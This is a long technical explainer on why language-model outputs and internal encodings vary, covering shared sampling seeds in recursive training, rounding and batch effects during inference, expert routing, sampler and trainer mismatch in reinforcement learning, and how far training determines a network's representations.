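The first rule filled the text with stock phrases. After three generations, every sample from StableLM-2-1.6B contained the same string of capitalised words, which occurred in none of the prompts. Liu and Han traced the string to two samples from the untrained generation, where the draws from seed 42 had produced it by chance.

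Liu and Han then gave the collapsed model a separate seed for each request, to test whether it had learned the phrase or produced it only because of the shared draws. Variety recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of samples. A model trained with independent seeds never produced it, even when it generated text with seed 42. So the collapsed model had learned the phrase because of an arbitrary choice of seed, and the shared draws raised its frequency from about half of the samples to all of them. Liu and Han measured only text, so their results don't show how much the model's internal encoding changed.

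In another test, only 30% of requests used the repeated seed. After three generations, the phrase "La County Public Access" appeared in 43% of the outputs from those requests and in none of the others, although the same model wrote both. Independent draws began to reproduce a phrase at a substantial rate only once it was in about 15% of the training texts.

Changing the shared seed each generation slows the growth of stock phrases but doesn't reliably prevent it. In longer runs, one phrase reached 15% of samples and another 30% by the eighth generation. At a temperature of 0.7, the collapse didn't occur even with a repeated seed. Even with independent seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, and one of them produced long runs of brackets and punctuation. The measure of variety didn't detect this because the incoherent samples differed from one another.

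Most of these results come from a single run per condition, with small models and one training recipe. However, the same use of seeds occurs in published work. Liu and Han examined the code and data from an earlier study of recursive training by Kazdan and colleagues, which used Gemma-2-27B. The code sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time with a single seed setting and requests 64 continuations of each. When Liu and Han sent this kind of request to a stand-in model, they got 64 distinct texts, each copied 64 times. In one round of the released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. This is consistent with copying by the sampler, but doesn't show how much the copies affected that study's conclusions.

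Liu and Han recommend computing a separate seed for each request from the run's seed, the generation and the request's number. This lets the run use a single starting seed without any two requests sharing the same random draws.

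## Rounding differences when a trained model runs

Servers often give different answers to the same prompt even when they use greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines traced most of this variation to the way servers process many users' requests together.

### A thousand greedy answers

Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model produced 80 different completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

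The experimenters then replaced some of the model's kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts matched.

### Why server load changes the answer

The usual forward pass of a language model is run-to-run deterministic, meaning that the same computation always gives exactly the same output. It has no atomic additions, whose varying order causes rounding differences in training and is a common explanation for differences when a trained model runs. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result had the same bits.

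*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* confirms this for two widely used programs on several types of Nvidia GPU. Results were bit-identical as long as the GPU type, software, number format, number of GPUs and batch size stayed the same. The only exception was a kernel that did use atomic additions, for certain compressed models.

A busy server runs many requests through the model together in a batch, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. Kernels adapt to the batch size for speed, which can change the order in which they add numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a GPU that has two cores and a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, each core adds two of the numbers, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core handles whole requests, and the result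 is ((a + b) + c) + d. Each order gives the same bits every time, but the two orders can round differently.

Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, shows what this does to a sum:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 → 1.0078

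(1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 → 1

Kernels usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 when they store the result. Adding the terms in a different order then changes a stored result only if it pushes the total across a rounding boundary. A layer stores thousands of results, so this usually happens to a few of them.

In the tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changing the words in other users' requests in the same batch never affected the request under study. Only the shape of the batch mattered, and for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected how the model processed the prompt. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

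### Making the sums independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it. Operations that handle each number separately are generally batch-invariant already. Thinking Machines had to change the three operations that add up many numbers.

Normalization divides a token's activations by their root mean square, which requires a sum of squares. If each core handles whole tokens, the order of each sum is the same for any batch size. But with only a few tokens some cores would be idle, so fast kernels split each sum between several cores, which changes the order of addition and can change how the result rounds. The simplest fix is to never split the sums. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those run quickly anyway.

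In matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output table into tiles and gives each core a tile. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so fast kernels also split the sums. For small batches, they switch to hardware instructions that add in a different order. Using one tile size and one instruction for every batch avoids both problems, but was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

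Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens in the text, and a server may process those tokens in several pieces. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has already stored 80 tokens and is now processing 48 more. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, but if it handles all 128 together, it needs only four. Storing the new tokens before adding anything solves this because the blocks are then always the same.

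When the model generates text, it processes one new token per request at a time, and attention kernels have to split these long sums to be fast. The number of pieces normally depends on how many cores are free, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

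To measure the overall slowdown, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention.

### How a tiny difference changes a word

Yuan and colleagues show where two answers from the same model to the same question diverge. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know".

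The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It was ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the neighbouring number would account for the whole change.

The same shift has almost no effect when the model strongly prefers one token. If a token has probability p and one serious rival, a shift of δ in the score difference changes p by about

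p(1 − p) × δ.

For a shift of 0.125, that is 3.1 percentage points at p = 50% but only 0.1 at p = 99%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this with several models on three types of Nvidia GPU and one from Huawei. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other questions and recorded the ten highest token probabilities at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the ten were close to zero, so the 90% figure mainly reflects tokens unlikely to be selected. The scores varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied mostly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, as the formula predicts. The pattern was similar for models with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

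Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found less. These results may not conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Fu and colleagues kept the GPU and batch size fixed and changed the other questions in the batch. Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size.

How often a word changes depends on how often the top two tokens are nearly tied. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 points across models, but about 1% of gaps were below 0.1. Running a model in bfloat16 on a different type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 points.

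For gaps this small, the share below some value x is roughly 0.1 × x. A shift of 0.063 points therefore exceeds the gap at about 0.6% of positions. Half of those shifts widen the gap instead of closing it, so the chance p of a changed token is about 0.3%. Over an answer of L tokens, the chance of at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^L,

which is about 60% for 300 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, the shift is about 0.00002 points and the chance falls to 0.03%. A fuller version of this calculation, which uses the whole distribution of shifts, typically came within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured rates. A tenfold smaller rounding error gives only about ten times fewer changed tokens, so extra precision makes changes rarer without ruling them out.

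### Changing the hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They reported variations of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length. Both figures are standard deviations across the 12 configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, using greedy decoding in bfloat16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The table gives the results for all four models on the same problems.

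| Model | Accuracy in bfloat16 (standard deviation, points) | Accuracy in FP16 | Accuracy in 32 bits | Length in bfloat16 (standard deviation, tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with three more significant bits than bfloat16. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two, so their answers had far more room to diverge. For every AIME problem, the first model's answers diverged between at least two of the 12 configurations, on average after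 about 46 tokens.

Running everything in 32 bits nearly removes the variation but doubles memory use and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It uses about a third less memory than full 32-bit operation and is nearly as stable.

LayerCast makes the rounding differences between GPUs very small but doesn't eliminate them. ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, eliminates them in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. It runs these layers on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which follow a published rounding standard. It avoids tensor cores, the GPU's fast circuits for matrix multiplication, because they add numbers differently in each hardware generation. It also fixes the order of every sum based only on the matrix sizes. In seven test cases, the linear layers gave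 bit-for-bit identical results on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs.

In tests of three models on four benchmarks, bfloat16 produced different texts on different GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, the texts differed for only one problem across all 12 model-benchmark combinations. An H100 attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't control changed the choice at a single near-tied token, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

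Cooper and colleagues also found a difference that looked like rounding but came from the prompts. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight used different prompts. Outputs for up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs until the researchers held the date constant.

A more radical option is to compute with integers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on every hardware and software backend tested.

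### Deterministic modes in serving software

SGLang and vLLM both offer a deterministic mode with batch-invariant kernels, but users have to turn it on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced the first version of SGLang's mode. In 50 trials with varying batches, ordinary SGLang gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode gave only one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

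The modes now cover more models and hardware. SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes a mixture-of-experts model, which the first version did not support. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware as supported and includes DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the tested models, but still describes the feature as beta.

Speed remains the main obstacle to deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could force its whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Its method generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them with a fixed computation and rolls back if the results differ.

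Other systems keep most of the fast kernels and control the conditions under which they run. Zhao and colleagues' system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries during generation. This works because most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that a server can break batch invariance even when every kernel is batch-invariant, because it chooses between kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice.

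| System | Time compared with ordinary serving | Time with batch-invariant modes in the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| *BlockLock* | 1.05–1.07 times | More than 2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 times | 1.67–10.3 times |

The rows use different models and workloads, and the BlockLock tests had only four requests per batch. Still, the results suggest that determinism no longer has to double the cost of serving. These systems don't guarantee the same output if the GPU type or software version changes. Image generators also give different results in different batches, and *Reproducible by Seed?* found no published test of an equivalent fix for them.

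### Is the encoding stochastic?

On an ordinary server, the same weights and input can give different activations, so to the user the encoding is technically stochastic. An operator who records the shape of each batch can treat it as a second input, like the noise ε in a variational autoencoder, which makes the encoding a fixed function again. Unlike ε, batch shape depends on other users' traffic, so setting a random seed can't reproduce it.

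The disturbance is small, however. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that major updates to kernel libraries moved a model's internal activation vectors by 1% to 5% of their length. It ranks batch size among the weaker influences, below number format, attention method and GPU type. Even a 5% shift leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the old and new vectors. For comparison, leaving 10% dropout on gives about 0.9 in a wide layer.

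If the activation vectors of two inputs have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between them is 45% of that length, nine times the 5% shift. Rounding can therefore blur the difference between nearly identical inputs, but it is very unlikely to make clearly different inputs look the same. At the output, the median gap between the top two tokens is 60 to 300 times the median bfloat16 shift of 0.063 points. The weights determine which property each direction represents, and changing the batch doesn't alter the weights.

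### When rounding selects another expert

Mixture-of-experts models are a harder case, because a tiny change can change which sub-networks run. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the sub-networks, called experts, and uses only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose it uses two of four experts, with scores of 2, 1.01, 1 and 0. In a common design, the softmax of the two chosen scores sets their shares of the layer's output, here 73% and 27%. If rounding lowers the second score by 0.02, the third expert replaces the second, and 27% of the output comes from a different expert.

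Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured these switches in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then processed the same texts with Megatron, a program for training. The two programs chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, and for 94% of tokens their choices differed in at least one layer.

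These switches affected the output less than you might expect from the 94% figure, probably because near-ties usually involve the lowest-ranked of the chosen experts, which contributes least. The average KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, which is zero when they match, was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 in a similar test with Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. But large disagreements, where one program gave a token more than twice the probability that the other did, were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in Qwen3-8B.

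The comparison was between two programs, and changing the batch within one program may cause fewer routing switches. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) varied the surrounding batch and got three or four distinct outputs from the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b in each of five repeats, but did not record which experts the model used. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the model in the Feynman test, is also a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its 80 texts may have come from routing switches.

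Evidence from training supports the idea that the switches begin at near-ties. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared runs that differed only in rounding. During the first 16 training steps, the changed routing decision had the smaller margin in 97% to 100% of random pairs of one changed and one unchanged decision. Later, as the weights diverged, decisions with large margins changed too.

In these models, rounding can occasionally change which experts encode a token, as well as the exact values of its activations. It does not change what the experts have learned.

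### When rounding reaches the weights

In ordinary use, a rounding difference can affect only the answer being generated, but in reinforcement learning it can also affect the model's weights. One program, the sampler, generates answers, and a reward function scores them. A second program, the trainer, recomputes the probability of each token and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The basic method assumes that the model being trained also generated the answers. The two programs use the same weights but round differently, so the trainer learns from answers that came, in effect, from a slightly different model.

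Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary trainer reproduced the sampler's probability bit for bit for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. These differences add up over an answer. If the divergence averages 0.001 per token, it totals about 4.1 over 4,096 tokens, and the trainer would typically give the whole answer about 1/60 of the probability the sampler gave it (e^4.1 ≈ 60).

Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token 50% and the trainer gives it 40%, the token appears too often in the training data, and a weight of 0.8 compensates.

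Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the same time as the divergence between sampler and trainer jumped. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it when sampler and trainer produced identical bits, which kept the divergence at exactly zero. Xin and colleagues report a similar collapse in an ordinary bfloat16 run and stable training when they matched the two programs. In their system, matching made generating the answers take only 3% longer per token and a complete training step up to 18% longer.

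For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the sampler used and made the trainer use the same ones. This halved the divergence to 0.00075, close to that of the model without experts, and prevented the collapses they had seen. It slowed training by about 3%. DeepSeek instead addressed the source of the mismatch. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's kernels are deterministic and batch-invariant throughout pretraining, later training and serving, so results match bit for bit between these stages.

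Importance weighting can keep training stable, but it doesn't make a run repeatable, because small rounding differences still reach the weights and later updates can amplify them. Repeatability requires deterministic arithmetic in both programs and fixed seeds. LMSYS used both to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, and two separate runs produced identical training curves.

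## What a task fixes in an encoding and what it leaves free

How much the encodings from two training runs can differ depends on how many encodings would do the task equally well. For most networks there are infinitely many such encodings, but some of the randomness in training narrows the choice.

### One function, many codes

Suppose a two-layer linear network receives two numbers that describe an object and has to output both unchanged. The first number, c, is the object's colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue), and the second, s, is its shape (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square). The network can use the hidden code (c, s). It can also use (4c, s/4), multiplying colour by 4 and shape by 1/4 in the first layer and undoing both in the second. Braun and colleagues analyse this kind of change, which replaces W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. In this example, Q stretches the colour axis and shrinks the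 shape axis.

The two codes produce identical outputs but different similarities between objects. In the first code, a red circle has a cosine similarity of 0 with both a red square and a blue circle. In the second, it has a similarity of 0.99 with the red square and −0.99 with the blue circle. Someone who inspected only the second network's activations might wrongly conclude that colour matters far more to the task than shape.

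If Q rotates the axes by 45°, the two hidden units carry (c + s)/√2 and (s − c)/√2. Each unit then responds to a mixture of colour and shape, but every similarity between objects is the same as in the first code.

### Codes that the training data determine

Braun and colleagues group the weights that minimise a two-layer linear network's training error into four overlapping classes, according to what else the weights minimise.

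| Class | What else the weights minimise | Similarity table of the hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost any table is possible |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost any table is possible |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | The squared hidden activations plus the squared second-layer weights | The training data determine it |
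| Minimum weight-norm solutions | The squared weights of both layers | The training data determine it |

A task can leave a network free to arrange its hidden activations in almost any way. In one example from Braun and colleagues, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and its inputs are random vectors that contain no information about that hierarchy. They found a general solution that places every item correctly even though its hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

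In the last two classes, the hidden code can vary only by a rotation or reflection. With the smallest representations, the similarity table for this task follows the hierarchy, so items close in the hierarchy have similar codes. With the smallest weights, the table reflects a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

Braun and colleagues prove that even the solutions with the lowest possible error on a new dataset include ones with nearly arbitrary codes. Even a rotation that the task leaves free has practical consequences. When they moved a network's weights through solutions that compute the same function, a linear decoder fitted to the original hidden activations quickly lost accuracy.

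### Spare units in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear function such as max(0, ·) removes much of this freedom, because the second layer can no longer undo an arbitrary mixing of the units. But a network can still rescale each unit, and if it has more units than it needs, the spare ones can also change the encoding.

The two-unit network for |x| has the hidden code (1, 0) for x = 1 and (0, 1) for x = −1, and these codes have a similarity of 0. Adding a third unit that always outputs 10 and has an output weight of zero does not change the function the network computes, but the codes become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their similarity rises to 0.99.

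Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function can affect the hidden code in only three ways: by adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them. For networks that use max(0, ·), they also examine how closely the similarity table can match a reference table, such as one from brain recordings. The range of possible correlations between the two tables grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are few enough compared with the number of input dimensions, the range at that limit runs from almost −1 to almost +1. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit, which is 44 units for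 ten images.

These statements describe what is possible, but ordinary training may never produce such extreme codes. Braun and colleagues had to use a special optimisation method to reshape a trained digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units. They made its activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

### The final layer of a language model

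A language model's outputs reveal more about its final layer than about earlier layers. For a text x, the final layer produces a list of M activations, f(x), and each token y has a learned vector g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, which goes into the softmax. Many classifiers have the same form.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an established theorem about such models. If two models with the same M give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a single invertible matrix A converts the final activations of one into those of the other. In this sense the probabilities identify the code. The proof uses the fact that the softmax denominator cancels in a ratio of probabilities. For any reference token y₀,

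ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Let L be a matrix whose columns are the difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) for M tokens y, chosen so that the columns are linearly independent. The probabilities determine the M numbers Lᵀf(x). A second model with the same probabilities has L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The theorem's diversity condition requires the activations and the token vectors to vary in all M dimensions. This is only possible with more tokens than dimensions, which language models have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions.

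The matrix A can stretch as well as rotate, so the codes (c, s) and (4c, s/4) would count as equivalent under the theorem. By the stricter standard of Kornblith and colleagues, which allows only rotations and reflections, two networks can agree exactly on every probability and still have different codes. A comparable result for earlier layers remains an open problem.

### Nearly equal probabilities

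Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent codes. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this implication can fail, at least when the difference between the probabilities is measured by KL divergence.

Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph a 99.98% probability of showing a truck. The first gives "car" 0.0199% and "ship" 0.0001%, and the second gives the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.001, because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. But the score for "car" is 5.3 higher than the score for "ship" in the first model and 5.3 lower in the second, so the photograph's encoding is nearer to those of cars in the first model and nearer to those of ships in the second.

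The proof builds a pair of models like this, with the same clusters of inputs arranged in a different order in each. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident without changing their activations. In a simulation, as the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for codes that match up to a linear map, never rose above 0.001.

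Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which they gave only two activations in the final layer so that they could plot the codes. In one training run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the linear similarity between their codes was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so they illustrate the rearranged clusters better than the theorem. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for arranging clusters.

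A later paper shows what kind of agreement would be enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if the scores themselves are close, the final activations must be nearly equivalent up to a linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no label is too improbable. If every probability is at least τ, then

average squared score difference ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

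With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would still allow an average squared difference of more than 2,300. The paper shows that the formula can't be improved much.

The gap matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, the teacher's activations encoded both a bird's species and one of 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of its crest. Students trained to match the teacher's species probabilities by KL divergence named species well, but a linear classifier identified the attribute from their activations only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. Students trained to match the scores instead were at best 17 percentage points less accurate than the teacher on attributes, and they were somewhat worse at naming species.

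### Noise in the weights

Neither the outputs nor the test error determines a single code, but noise in the weights can make the choice of code less arbitrary. We can see this in a network with just two weights.

The network computes w₂w₁x and has to learn w₁w₂ = 1. Its hidden activation is w₁x, so (1, 1), (4, 1/4) and (−1, −1) are three different codes for the same function. Now add independent noise to each weight, e₁ and e₂, both with mean zero and variance s². For x = 1, the error is

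(w₁ + e₁)(w₂ + e₂) − 1 = w₁e₂ + w₂e₁ + e₁e₂,

and the average squared error is

s²(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴.

The last term is small and the same for every solution. The noise adds about 2s² to the loss at (1, 1) and about 16s² at (4, 1/4), because the large weight multiplies the noise on the small one. The added loss is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the noise determines the size of the hidden activation but not its sign.

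Noise on the input has no such effect. If x becomes x + e, the output is w₂w₁(x + e) = x + e, so the error is e for any pair of weights with w₂w₁ = 1.

In the colour-and-shape network, weight noise adds about 8s² to the expected error with the code (c, s) and about 64s² with the stretched code. The increase is the same 8s² for every rotated version of (c, s), so the rotation is free, as the sign was. Braun and colleagues prove that in all two-layer linear networks, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under weight noise. The similarity table of these solutions therefore depends only on the training data. Input noise selects the least-squares solutions, whose codes can be almost anything.

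The effect partly carries over to nonlinear networks. In the |x| network, noise on the spare unit's output weight adds 100s² to the squared error, while noise on all the other weights together adds about 2s² when x = 1. Braun and colleagues trained eight digit classifiers and altered each in ways that preserved its function. Adding noise to the weights then raised the test error faster in networks with rescaled or spare units than in the originals. Duplicated units did less harm, because the noise on the copies partly averages out.

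### Minibatch noise as a selector

Nobody normally adds noise to the weights on purpose, but minibatch training has a similar effect, through its implicit penalty on the squared length of the batch gradient. Suppose the labels in the two-weight example contain some unpredictable noise, so that y = x + ε. With the loss ½(w₂w₁x − y)² and w₁w₂ = 1, the gradients for a single example are −εw₂x and −εw₁x. Their squared length is

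ε²x²(w₁² + w₂²),

which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), just like the cost of weight noise. The same calculation works for any two-layer linear network. If the label noise is independent and equally strong on every output, the minibatch penalty is proportional to the main cost of equal noise on every weight, and the two favour exactly the same codes.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, prove a much stronger result for deep linear networks. They compare two networks that may differ in width and depth, and whose inputs are transformed by different invertible matrices. When both networks minimise the loss plus the minibatch penalty, with a very small learning rate and no weight decay, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*,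 point out that almost no solutions that minimise the loss alone have this property, since inserting an invertible matrix between two layers destroys it. The title refers to a conjecture that large models trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way.

Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer linear networks on handwritten digits and scrambled the second network's images with a random matrix. The similarity tables of all pairs of layers became almost perfectly aligned. Networks with the nonlinear function tanh gave a similar result.

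### Two findings about weight decay

Weight decay also pushes the two-weight network towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), as it does in the uvx network of Das and colleagues. Braun and colleagues find that the smallest weights give a unique similarity table, while Ziyin and colleagues prove that networks trained with weight decay instead of minibatch noise generally don't match. These results are compatible because they compare different pairs of networks.

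Suppose a second colour-and-shape network receives the colour as 4c instead of c and still has to output (c, s). Its two layers together must multiply the colour by 1/4. The smallest weights that do this multiply it by 1/2 in each layer, so the hidden code is (2c, s), whereas the first network's is (c, s). The similarity between a red circle and a red square is therefore 0.6 in the second network and 0 in the first. Rescaling the colour changes the similarities even though the inputs carry the same information. A different seed wouldn't change them, because each network's table of similarities is unique given its inputs.

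The minibatch penalty depends on the size of the hidden activations, not on the size of the first-layer weights. Under that penalty, both networks use (c, s) or a rotation of it, and the second network's activations are about 1.7 times as large as the first's. Weight decay can therefore remove the influence of the starting weights without making networks with different views of the data agree.

Training recipes often combine both, which produces a compromise between the two kinds of balance. Ziyin and colleagues tested this with small networks using max(0, ·), again transforming the second network's inputs. The match disappeared under strong weight decay. Batch size made little difference. This fits the theorem, because a larger batch weakens the penalty without moving its lowest point. But weaker noise should also take longer to act, so the test doesn't establish that noise caused the match.

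### How far the theorems reach

The matching theorem assumes that prediction errors don't depend on the input. If the network fits every label exactly, all the gradients are zero and the penalty has no effect. In practice, the errors are usually larger for some kinds of input than for others, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the lowest point then no longer gives matching codes. Transforming the labels differently for the two networks also breaks the match.

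The proof locates the lowest point of the penalised loss but doesn't show that training reaches it. At a low learning rate, the influence of the starting weights can fade very slowly, as it did in Das and colleagues' image classifiers. The matching solution can also lie where the curvature of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Each step then overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there.

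Linearity is the most restrictive assumption. Theiss and colleagues show that in ReLU networks, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function can restore a unique similarity table. Under their conditions, spare features disappear, and the table weights each remaining feature in proportion to its contribution to the output. But in nonlinear networks, the task may not determine which function the network computes.

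One example is XOR, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training networks with two hidden units from random starts gave six distinct solutions in two families. Networks in both families give the correct answer for all four input pairs, but the two families compute different functions between those inputs, and their similarity tables are nearly uncorrelated. Choosing the smallest weights fixes the table for each function, but the random start can still determine which function the network learns.

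## How alike the encodings of separately trained networks are

The measured similarity between separately trained networks depends on what researchers compare. Two networks can have layers that are nearly identical by one measure but almost no neurons in common.

### Whole layers

A standard way to compare layers is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. The experimenter runs the same inputs through both networks, subtracts each unit's average activation, and fills in a similarity table for each network with the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. "Kernel" is a mathematical name for such a table and has nothing to do with GPU kernels. If K and L are the two tables,

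CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

CKA is unaffected by any change to the code that leaves the tables the same, such as reordering the units or rotating the axes. In the colour-and-shape network, the code (c, s) and its version rotated by 45° have a CKA of 1, while (c, s) and the stretched code (4c, s/4) have a CKA of 0.71. Large activations also dominate the score. Suppose the objects have a third property, texture (t), and the inputs include every combination of the three. The codes (4c, s/4) and (4c, t/4) then have a CKA above 0.9999, even though only the first encodes shape and only the second encodes texture.

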